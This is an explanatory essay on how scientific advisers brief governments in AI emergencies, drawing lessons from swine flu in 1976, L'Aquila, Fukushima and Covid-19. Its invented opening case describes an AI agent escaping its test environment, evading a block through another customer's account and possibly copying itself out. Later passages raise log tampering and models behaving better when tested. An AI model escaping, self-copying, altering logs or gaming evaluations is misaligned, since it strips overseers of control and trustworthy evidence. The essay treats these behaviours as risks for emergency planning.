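# Scientific and technical advice to governments in an AI emergency

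## What advisers do in an emergency, and what counts as an AI emergency

When a flood, an epidemic or a nuclear accident threatens a country, ministers ask scientists what is happening, what is likely to come next and which responses would work. The ministers then decide what to do and answer for the result. Governments have begun to prepare for the same process in emergencies that involve artificial intelligence. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In October 2026 British officials were working out how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little human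 supervision.

The following case is invented, numbers included.

- **06:10.** Engineers at an AI company find that an agent has logged in to a rented server outside the sealed environment where they were testing it. They block the connection. Twenty minutes later the traffic resumes through another customer's account.
- **07:30.** The company telephones the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI systems. Two AISI specialists start reading the logs.
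- **09:00.** The specialists report that the agent is sending out a large encrypted file in pieces. The file may be test data. It may be a copy of the agent itself.
- **10:30.** Officials from six departments meet. They learn that the data centre running the agent also runs the appointment system for 60 hospitals.
- **12:00.** The scientific advisers put the chance that the agent is copying itself at 15%, and add that they have little confidence in the figure. A third of the logs are missing, and the company expects to recover them by 18:00.
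- **13:00.** The minister must order the data centre to shut down, or wait for the logs.

The minister cannot judge the logs herself, so before lunch she needs others to tell her what the logs mean and how far to trust that interpretation. The case also assumes that she has the legal power to give the order. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that a UK AI bill create emergency powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

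### What makes it an emergency

An AI emergency is an event or credible warning, caused by or involving an AI system, that requires government decisions within hours, days or a few weeks. This definition depends more on the deadline than on the damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI *catastrophe* at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. At 13:00 in the invented case, nobody has died and nothing has broken, but it is already an emergency because the minister has to make a decision that afternoon. Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of jobs to automation, fall outside the definition even though they can be far larger.

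British law also covers harm that has not yet occurred. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 applies to any event or situation that "may cause" serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's central manual for crisis management, applies this to events that have not yet happened. It also classifies crises by how much warning they give. A "rising tide" crisis builds over days, weeks or months, while a "rapid onset" crisis comes with little or no notice.

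AI emergencies take four forms, and each sets the advisers a different problem.

An *attack aided by AI* has a human attacker behind it. In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Advisers work much as they would on any cyberattack, but faster. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had found recent AI-assisted attackers exploiting old weaknesses. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

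With an *AI system acting without authorisation*, there may be no attacker to arrest, deter or negotiate with. OpenAI agents took unauthorised actions against several organisations in 2026, including the Australian government. After one such incident, at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a parliamentarian wrote a letter, published by the UK Parliament, asking the government which reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. The severe version is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

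An *infrastructure failure involving AI* occurs when a power grid, payment network or air traffic system stops working partly because of an AI component. The Strategist gives the example of unexpected interactions that cascade across connected systems. It can take days to learn whether AI was involved. In the weeks around the DWP attack, online systems failed at both Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Vanguard listed these failures without attributing either to AI.

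When there is a *warning before any damage*, advisers have no incident to examine. AISI sent the prime minister such a warning by letter in November 2026. Its scientists wrote that AI capabilities could outrun human control, though they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Such a warning counts as an emergency only if it is credible and some decision cannot wait.

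### One question, from the committee to the experts and back

Britain has documented its procedure for emergency science advice in unusual detail, which makes it a convenient standard case. COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the government's crisis committee. SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, gives COBR one coordinated account of the science. In an AI emergency, a minister might ask whether a shutdown would stop an AI agent.

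The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate the COBR committee, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the department that leads on the risk. The *Amber Book* contains no presumption in favour of activation, but in doubtful cases it advises activating COBR and standing it down later if necessary. Officials normally meet before ministers do. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state chairs the ministerial meeting, whose decisions bind the whole government.

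The two official texts differ slightly on who can activate SAGE. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) allows only COBR to do so, while the *Amber Book* gives the decision to the Cabinet Office, in consultation with the Government Office for Science and the lead department. In practice the same few officials would be talking to one another, but a disagreement over who has the authority could delay activation. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser can also call a "precautionary SAGE" without COBR for a risk that is escalating or imminent, and did so in 2024 over bird flu in American livestock. This route is probably more useful for a warning that comes before any damage.

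The Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE, though a department's own chief scientist sometimes does. SAGE has no fixed membership. For known risks, officials should have a list of likely participants ready, and the UK government tells them to choose the most appropriate experts rather than the most accessible. The government's annex of advice providers covers risks from flooding and food safety to radioactive release, but has no entry for AI. The secretariat would therefore have to build much of the list after the emergency began, and some of the people who know the agent best would be employees of the company that lost track of it.

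SAGE then divides the question among subgroups. One might read the logs, another might work out how long a full copy would take, and a third might assess what the hospitals would lose. Each subgroup has a chair, and at least one participant also attends the main SAGE meetings to report findings and bring back requests. The main committee peer reviews the subgroups' work "as far as it is possible", and seeks outside scrutiny if there is time. This review is less thorough than a journal's. The remedy is to prepare advice before an emergency, so that SAGE starts from work that others have already reviewed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published one example of such preparation, a guide to help SAGE advise on an unidentified infectious disease, with likely areas of focus and a template agenda.

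SAGE answers with a consensus statement, and a good one also reports dissent. SAGE should say how many of its experts agree (all, the majority, most, some or few), where they differ and why, how uncertain they are, and what prevents them from being more certain. In the invented case, the statement might read as follows. All agree that the agent evaded one block. Most think the file is test data. Two members who have studied this family of models put the chance of self-copying nearer 40%, because they read one log entry as a completed transfer, while the others read it as a failed one. A shutdown would stop a copy still in progress but would not affect one that has finished.

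The *Amber Book* includes an indicative timetable for the second day of a crisis onwards. Officials meet three hours into the cycle, departments send in material for the second situation report at hour five, and ministers meet at hour seven. Experts who receive a question from the officials' meeting therefore have about two hours to answer it in time for the written summary that ministers see. The Chief Scientific Adviser usually represents SAGE at the ministerial meeting and must explain the full range of its views, including those from outside his or her own field.

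Ministers then weigh the scientific advice against other considerations. The Treasury handles economic advice separately, and other teams supply legal, logistical and intelligence advice, which a policy team combines into options. COBR's default aims include protecting life, keeping everyday services running and upholding the rule of law. In the example, the first two conflict because the shutdown that might contain the agent would also disrupt appointments at 60 hospitals. SAGE can estimate both effects but has no mandate to say which matters more.

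### The adviser's tasks

Much of the advisers' work comes down to four tasks, which are easy to blur when everyone is tired.

*Establishing what happened* means separating what the evidence shows from what people infer from it. In the DWP attack, for example, staff detected the incident on a Thursday night, the department took services offline as a precaution, and it confirmed a deliberate attack on the Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister's statement about AI tools came on the Monday, and IBTimes UK cautioned readers not to treat it as a finished forensic finding. The department did not need to know about the AI tools to take services offline. An adviser can save a minister a lot of time by telling her which facts the decision depends on and which can wait.

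*Estimating what comes next* calls for scenarios, each with a likelihood and an impact. One will usually be a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario that planners use to decide how much to prepare. In the example, it might be that the agent has copied itself to three cloud providers and is breaking into others. Planners would put response teams on call for that, even though they thought it unlikely. Scenarios can count as plausible even when their probability is very low. At the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, the classified national risk assessment included scenarios with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, according to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* from the Institute for Government, a think tank. A minister who mistakes such a scenario for a forecast will overreact, and may stop listening to advisers after learning that it wasn't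 one.

*Setting out options* includes finding options nobody has asked about. The minister was choosing between shutting down the data centre and waiting. An engineer might know that technicians could take 40 minutes or less to isolate the racks that hold the agent and leave the hospitals running, with perhaps a 70% chance of success. The adviser explains the advantages, drawbacks and practical limits of each option and leaves the decision to the minister.

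*Saying what would change the estimate* may be the most useful of the four tasks, although the SAGE guidance does not list it separately. The precautionary SAGE of 2024 did discuss thresholds for further action. If advisers say "15%, and if the missing logs show a second destination we would say 70%", the minister knows what to watch for and when to reconvene, which she could not learn from "15%" alone.

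All of this assumes that the decision maker can follow the briefing. A minister who has lived through floods has some sense of what a flood does, but few ministers have a similar sense of an AI agent that finds ways around attempts to block it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, proposes advisers who can quickly brief national security officials on AI risks, especially unintuitive ones such as loss of control.

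### Kinds of uncertainty, and confidence

"We are uncertain" can mean at least four things, and the right response differs for each.

Some uncertainty comes from *chance*. If the agent tries 20 passwords and each has a 5% chance of working, it has a 64% chance of getting in somewhere, but reading the logs can't predict which attempt will succeed. Other uncertainty comes from *missing knowledge*. The file either is or isn't a copy of the agent, and the logs at 18:00 may show which. Advisers can reduce only this second kind of uncertainty by waiting.

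Explaining why experts disagree is more useful than averaging their estimates. Suppose one specialist says 5% and another says 45% because they disagree about one log entry. If advisers report 25%, they give a figure that neither specialist holds and leave out the source of the disagreement. They should spend the next hour examining that log entry.

*Doubt about the model itself* is the hardest to put into a briefing. Every estimate in the example assumes that the logs are accurate, but an agent that can evade a block might also have altered them. Suppose the advisers would put the chance of self-copying at 10% if the logs are accurate and 60% if they were altered, and think there is a one in ten chance that they were altered. The combined figure is 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%), and two-fifths of it comes from the possibility of altered logs. People under pressure tend to quote the 10% and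 leave the assumption in a footnote.

Probability also differs from analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Imagine two reports that both put the chance of escape at 20%. One rests on 200 earlier test runs, of which 40 ended in escape. The other rests on the hunches of two engineers. One more piece of evidence would hardly change the first estimate but could move the second to 2% or 70%. A busy listener can easily mistake low confidence for low probability, but it means that the estimate may soon change, which is a reason to find out what it would take to get more evidence. Officials can define words such as "likely" with a table of probabilities, but advisers need to state their confidence in a separate sentence.

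### Why waiting is a decision

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but it can also remove options. Suppose that in the invented case a shutdown costs £10 million in lost services, and an escaped copy would do £500 million of damage. Shutting down at 13:00 costs £10 million whatever the agent is doing. If the minister instead waits until 18:00 and learns from the logs whether the file is harmless, she pays nothing in the 85% of cases where it is. In the other 15%, she either shuts down then, for the same £10 million, or finds that the copy has already escaped.

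The decision then depends on how likely the copy is to finish in those five hours. If the chance is 5%, waiting costs about £5 million on average and she should wait. If it is 20%, waiting costs about £16 million and she should act. Waiting and acting have the same average cost at roughly 12%. She had asked whether the agent was copying itself, but she most needed to know how fast it could do so.

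Real ministers will not have such clean figures, and many would give irreversible harm more weight than an average does. That favours acting early, especially when the action is easy to undo. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* records that COBR decided to close UK airspace immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ministers could always reopen it.

AI may shorten the time available. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and at the time an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said the speed of the technology relative to the governments that must respond kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Time also passes before any minister hears of the problem. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers up to 24 hours after discovering an incident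 to notify the government. The company in the invented case telephoned after 80 minutes. Had it used the full 24 hours, the call would have come at 06:10 the next morning, twelve hours after the missing logs arrived.

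## Earlier emergencies and what the inquiries found

The minister in the invented case had one afternoon, but in March 1976 President Gerald Ford had about two weeks to decide whether to vaccinate the entire American population against a strain of influenza that had killed one man. He went ahead, and the epidemic never came. In 2020 British ministers faced a real pandemic and acted too late. Acting early would have been good advice in only one of these emergencies, so the more useful lessons are about how the experts formed their advice and how much of it reached leaders.

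### Swine flu, United States, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four cases, including the dead man. Specialists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 would have had no antibodies against it. By March investigators had counted 13 sick men and perhaps 500 infections at Fort Dix. They had also searched the rest of New Jersey, other Army camps and, through the World Health Organization, other countries, and had found no spread between people anywhere else.

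The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned two Harvard academics to find out how the government had made its decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs a meeting of the CDC's vaccine advisers on 10 March. Everyone at the meeting thought a pandemic was possible. One eminent virologist thought it very likely, but most of the others put the chance between 2% and 20%. They kept these figures to themselves because they regarded them as personal judgement rather than science. Members whose estimates were 2% and 20% could agree that the risk was real and that manufacturers should make a vaccine, so they never discovered that their estimates differed tenfold. Some may also have had separate estimates for spread and severity. If each was 2%, the chance of a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

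Members gave their private odds to interviewers a year or more later, when they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

Over the next two weeks the judgement went from scientists to officials to the president, and it became more alarming along the way, although nobody had found a new outbreak.

| Date | Who was speaking | What they said or thought |
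|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Vaccine advisers, privately | Mostly a 2% to 20% chance that the virus would spread |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo meant for the White House | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | A health official, when Health Secretary David Mathews asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the budget director | A major epidemic was coming and would kill a million Americans |
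| 22 March | Theodore Cooper, assistant secretary for health, to Ford | Possible, probability unknown |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

The official who answered "unknown" was trying to be honest, but Mathews took the answer as a reason to act. He told the interviewers that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough, because no politician could explain to voters after a pandemic that he had thought a 2% or 5% risk too small to spend money on. Sencer and Cooper were proud that they had refused to put a number on the risk, which left Mathews and Ford to supply their own.

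Ford tried to check the advice. He invited leading scientists to the Cabinet Room and asked for a show of hands, then for objections. Every hand went up and nobody objected. He offered to hear any doubts in private, and waited in the Oval Office for a few minutes. But many of his guests assumed that he had already decided and that the meeting was for show, so their unanimity was weak evidence, and Ford had no way of knowing that. One of them later regretted not having told him to hold off on immunisation until they were sure that the threat was real.

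The plan also joined two decisions that had different deadlines. The two-week limit was arguably real for making the vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in eggs and had to secure the eggs quickly, but the decision to inject it could have waited. At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A reporter at the meeting recalled that nobody answered. Sencer's memo then presented production and mass immunisation as a single choice, "go or no go". Officials left Alexander off the guest list for the Cabinet Room.

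Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, whereas an infected person falls ill within days, and air passengers could spread the virus across the country before the clinics caught up. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested to Ford that the military might find a way to vaccinate everyone in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up. Leading sceptics later claimed that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a second outbreak. That might have been too slow for a virus like the one of 1918, but Ford needed to compare stockpiling on that timetable with immediate vaccination, and his advisers never presented him with that comparison.

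Immunisation began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, and more cases followed. Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, which would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. A severe pandemic would have killed far more people, but none came, so the programme had no benefit to offset the harm. Sencer lost his job, and reporters thought much less of the CDC afterwards.

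Neustadt and Fineberg wanted advisers to put numbers on their judgements. The numbers would be rough, but two experts who gave different ones would have to explain why. If doctors refused to give numbers, the leader should press Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? They also suggested that injections begin only after a trigger agreed in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

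Califano faced a related decision in February 1977. A different strain of flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only available vaccine against it was mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine. He added outsiders to the usual panel, opened the meeting to the public, listened to part of it, and released the mixed vaccine only for high-risk groups. Television cameras were there by accident. The press approved, and he could tell reporters that they had heard everything he had heard. It was a much narrower decision than Ford's, as Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge, so it doesn't prove that the open procedure would have worked in 1976.

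### L'Aquila, Italy, 2009

For months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, frightened people by predicting a larger one from measurements of radon gas. On 30 March a magnitude 4 shock struck. That day Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a regional official by telephone that he had called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila to shut up "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. Police intercepted the call, and the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano later published extracts in which Bertolaso described the meeting as a media operation. In its press notice, his department said the purpose was to give citizens all the available information.

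The experts, members of a commission on major risks, met the following evening. According to the minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano also published, they thought a shock like the one that devastated the town in 1703 was unlikely to come soon. They saw no reason to think a run of small shocks meant a strong one was coming, and they held that no earthquake prediction had a scientific basis. One added that they could not absolutely rule out a large shock. Each statement was defensible on its own, but residents also needed to hear that L'Aquila lay in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones, and that its old houses might not withstand a strong shock whenever it came.

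The public heard a more comforting message. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television journalist that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. He was wrong about the physics. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few small shocks relieve almost none of the pressure. De Bernardinis also appears to have recorded the interview before the experts met, but the public took his statement as their conclusion.

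The earthquake, of magnitude 6.3, came at 3.32 on the morning of 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

In October 2012 a judge found seven men who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested, according to Physics World. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, examined the judge's almost 1,000 pages of reasoning and found that he had convicted the men for assessing the risk carelessly and for reassuring the public. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but reasoned that if science cannot predict an earthquake, it cannot predict the absence of one either. Many scientists believed instead that he had punished the men for failing to predict an earthquake.

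To link the reassurance to the deaths, the judge asked relatives how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors, whether they knew the outcome of the meeting, and what changed afterwards. He held the defendants responsible for the deaths of people who used to take precautions but stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance. He excluded others, such as an elderly woman who always slept near her door and would have died anyway because her roof collapsed too quickly for her to get out.

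The link did not hold up on appeal for most of the defendants. In 2014 the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal connection, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Three judges acquitted six of the seven defendants. They gave De Bernardinis a reduced, suspended sentence of two years, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. Italy's supreme court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute, whose former president was among the six. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

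The Science Media Centre noted that international bodies had warned that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments. That seems plausible, though a warning doesn't show what scientists actually did. The effect on candour would also depend on what the law punishes. Under the trial judge's reasoning, the legally safest thing to say was also the most useful: "We cannot rule out a strong earthquake, and your house may not survive one." But an expert could also get into trouble for alarming people, and the authorities had reported Giuliani for that. An adviser who fears both charges may prefer to say very little.

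The final verdicts might also discourage scientists from speaking in public. The only person who remained convicted was the official who had spoken on television, while the scientists, who had left most of the talking to others, were cleared. But if scientists avoid the cameras, nobody at the meeting may feel responsible for correcting a false reassurance. It would help if participants agreed before such a meeting ended who would speak for it, and if the experts checked the statement.

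### Fukushima, Japan, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power to the reactor cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Early the next morning Prime Minister Naoto Kan flew there with Haruki Madarame, chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission. Overheating fuel can produce hydrogen, and Kan asked whether there could be an explosion. Madarame said there would not, because the containment vessel around the reactor was filled with nitrogen and the hydrogen would have no oxygen to burn with.

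Kan had asked about the plant, but Madarame's answer was about the reactor vessel, and it was true only there. Hydrogen had leaked into the surrounding building, which was full of ordinary air, and at 15.36 the building around reactor 1 exploded. Kan's office learned of it from television. Kan would have known what to ask the engineers next if Madarame had given an equally short answer: "Not inside the vessel, but I can't speak for the building." Kan afterwards trusted his official advisers less and brought in outsiders of his own.

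British ministers needed to know whether their citizens should leave Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres from the plant. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened SAGE, which considered a reasonable worst case in which a reactor core melted and exploded, the wind carried the radioactive material towards Tokyo, and rain washed it down on the city. The scientists concluded that even then the serious danger to health would be within about 30 kilometres of the plant. On 15 March Beddington explained this by telephone to the British embassy in Tokyo and took questions.

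Madarame had said that an explosion would not happen. Beddington allowed that it might and explained what it would mean for people in Tokyo, so his answer did not depend on correctly predicting what the reactors would do next. The Foreign Office soon advised Britons to consider leaving Tokyo anyway, citing the changing situation at the plant and possible disruption to supplies and transport. Ministers may weigh things that a radiation estimate leaves out, but residents who heard both messages could reasonably have wondered which to follow.

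One weakness of the method is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. Kan received his own worst case on 25 March, two weeks into the accident, from Shunsuke Kondo, chair of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. Kondo assumed a longer chain of failures, including the loss of pools that held used fuel. He concluded that the authorities might have to move people living up to 170 kilometres away and let others leave voluntarily from as far as 250 kilometres, an area that included Tokyo. Neither scenario happened. The two competent teams reached opposite conclusions about Tokyo mainly because they made different assumptions about how many things would fail together. Leaders who are given a worst case should therefore ask which failures it leaves out.

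### Covid-19, United Kingdom, 2020

British ministers received warnings early. On 10 February 2020 SAGE's modelling subgroup wrote that there was a "realistic probability" that the virus was already spreading within the UK or soon would be. By 2 March it considered this highly likely. Planners were using a reasonable worst case in which four in five people caught the disease and hundreds of thousands died. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until 2 March and did not order a lockdown until 23 March.

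At first, both scientists and politicians aimed to flatten the epidemic's peak rather than stop its spread. On Friday 13 March, SAGE recorded a unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. By Monday it was advising more social distancing as soon as possible. New data had shown that the epidemic was further advanced than members had thought, but they were still underestimating its speed. They were working with a doubling time of five to six days, and a week later hospital data suggested three or four. Over a fortnight, cases that double every five and a half days multiply about sixfold, while cases that double every three and a half days multiply sixteenfold. When advisers give ministers a doubling time, they should also explain how wrong it might be.

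*Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) examined how the UK's four governments made decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that the response was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She thought the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. She found fault with the science, but more with how ministers used it.

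Ministers had not said what they wanted to achieve. Scientists asked to "reduce the impact" of an epidemic must guess how much disruption the government will accept. Some modellers assumed that no British government would order a lockdown, so they did little early work on one. The idea that people would tire of restrictions that began too soon also helped to justify waiting. Hallett found that this notion of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

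SAGE's consensus statements helped ministers by giving them one agreed account instead of a dozen competing ones. But a consensus can hide how much its members disagreed at first, as it had in 1976, and ministers who see only the result can't tell whether it reflects firm agreement or a compromise. The current guidance on reporting dissent partly fixes this.

Ministers then told the public that they were "following the science". The slogan suggested that the evidence pointed to one policy. SAGE could estimate infections, but it had no authority to weigh them against closed schools or lost jobs. The slogan also made the scientists look responsible for the restrictions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, stood beside Johnson at televised briefings and received abuse and threats. In 2021 two men accosted Whitty in a London park.

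The scientists also faced pressure from inside government. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reported Hallett's finding that a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government damaged the quality of advice and decisions, and that Downing Street and the Cabinet Office struggled to recruit senior leaders. Advisers may be less willing to deliver unwelcome news in such a culture, though the inquiry could not test how much difference it made.

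SAGE drew mainly on medicine, epidemiology, modelling and behavioural science. Economic advice went to ministers separately, and nobody was responsible for combining the two. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025), Prime Minister Keir Starmer acknowledged Hallett's findings that the advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling and that ministers had given too little thought to vulnerable people. These gaps made the slogan worse, because "the science" covered only part of what ministers were deciding.

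**How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented.** The inquiry's best-known figure is that delaying lockdown could have caused more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. They built a model of infection, hospital admission and death, and adjusted it until it reproduced the records from England's regions. They then reran it with the drop in transmission at lockdown happening a week earlier.

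The figure is smaller than the doubling time would suggest. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, so acting a week earlier would seem to prevent three-quarters of the deaths. One likely reason for the difference is that transmission had already started to fall before 23 March, because the government had asked people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact and many had complied.

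Critics raised the same point. The model assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as thoroughly as they obeyed the one on 23 March, although they would have had a week less of frightening news. If they had complied less, the benefit would have been smaller. Critics also objected that the estimate stops on 1 July. Some of the people spared in the spring might have died of the virus in the autumn, although doctors had better treatments by then and vaccination began in December. The model also left out the harm that lockdown itself does.

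The estimate still has value, because delay during a growing epidemic almost certainly causes harm. But the figure of 23,000 comes from one model, which makes a strong assumption about behaviour and uses data that nobody had on 16 March. It is better evidence of the harm the delay caused than of how much blame ministers deserve for it.

The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with Hallett's 19 recommendations, but some of its commitments were weaker than what she recommended. She wanted a register of experts for a wide range of emergencies, refreshed through open calls for applicants. The Government Office for Science already keeps a register and promised to improve its selection process during 2026, but it treats open calls as a longer-term ambition, partly because it might receive more applications than it could assess. It also accepts that no register will cover every emergency and plans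 to get faster at finding experts who are not on it, which may matter more for AI than the register itself.

Hallett also wanted governments to publish technical advice, including economic and social advice, routinely and as early as possible. The government kept its existing wording, that SAGE papers are published "as and when appropriate", and reserved the right to withhold advice when novel features of an emergency mean that publication could cause harm. Ministers could easily invoke that exception in an AI emergency, because almost everything would be novel and a published account of how an AI agent escaped might help someone repeat the escape.

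To support advisers, the government pointed to existing wellbeing services and guidance on personal and online security, and said it would review advisers' terms by 2027. It will also work out when to compensate universities and private companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE, in a way that protects the group's independence. Its plans for a long crisis include a central taskforce that would coordinate the data and analysis behind ministers' decisions. This could close the gap between scientific and economic advice if the taskforce receives good economic work.

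### How far these cases can guide advisers on AI

In three of these emergencies, the leader or the public heard a broader claim than the experts' judgement supported. Most of the CDC's advisers privately put the odds of an epidemic at 2% to 20%, but five days later the health secretary wrote of an epidemic that would kill a million people. Residents of L'Aquila heard "no danger", though the experts at the meeting had said only that a large shock was improbable. Kan took a remark about a vessel as an assurance about the whole power station. The cases come from different countries and sciences, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one country or field.

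These inquiries cannot show how often advice fails, because governments rarely investigate advice that worked. Suppose one in fifty earthquake swarms like L'Aquila's ends in disaster. An official who says "no danger" every time will be right 49 times out of 50, and no court will review the advice given on those 49 occasions. Britain's handling of the Tokyo question and Califano's 1977 meeting went reasonably well, but two successes are too few to establish that their methods caused the good results.

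Hindsight distorts the evidence too. If Ford's advisers had told him the chance of a pandemic was 10%, they would not have been proved wrong when none came. Witnesses also remember selectively, especially when they face prison or the loss of a reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledged that they had reconstructed their account from imperfect memories. Minutes and recordings made at the time deserve more weight. Advisers in an AI emergency could help any later inquiry by writing down their probabilities before they know the outcome.

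Much about 1976 would be familiar to an adviser on AI. There were few experts, they knew one another, and several had their own causes to advance. The president could not judge the science, and he rushed one decision because another had a real deadline. A minister dealing with a runaway AI agent might likewise have to isolate one server within the hour but have until evening to decide on a wider shutdown, so her advisers should give her a separate deadline for each decision.

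Access to the hazard would be very different in an AI emergency. No company owned the influenza virus or the fault under L'Aquila, and scientists outside government could study both. Fukushima is the closest comparison, because the Tokyo Electric Power Company owned the reactors and Kan depended on it for information, but anyone with a detector could measure the radiation outside the plant. The company that built an AI system may hold the model and most of the logs, and employ most of the people who understand them.

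Unlike the earlier hazards, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, so a reassuring result gives the adviser less evidence than a negative laboratory culture does for a virus. Advisers also have much less history to go on. Seismologists in L'Aquila could look back to 1703, and the flu experts had three well-documented pandemics, though Neustadt and Fineberg thought these too few for the confidence that some of the experts showed.

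If the company keeps a copy of the AI system and a record of its surroundings, investigators can rerun the same episode, perhaps hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. Seismologists could not do this with the fault under L'Aquila. In an emergency the work would have to start within hours, so the company would need to have preserved both before anyone asked.

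## Experiments on how uncertainty is worded and understood

The vaccine advisers of 1976 agreed on a statement without discovering that their individual estimates of the odds differed tenfold. American intelligence officials had made the same mistake 25 years earlier, and one of them spent much of his career trying to correct it.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the board that approved the US government's joint intelligence forecasts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%. The planner was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%,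 as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first chose 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

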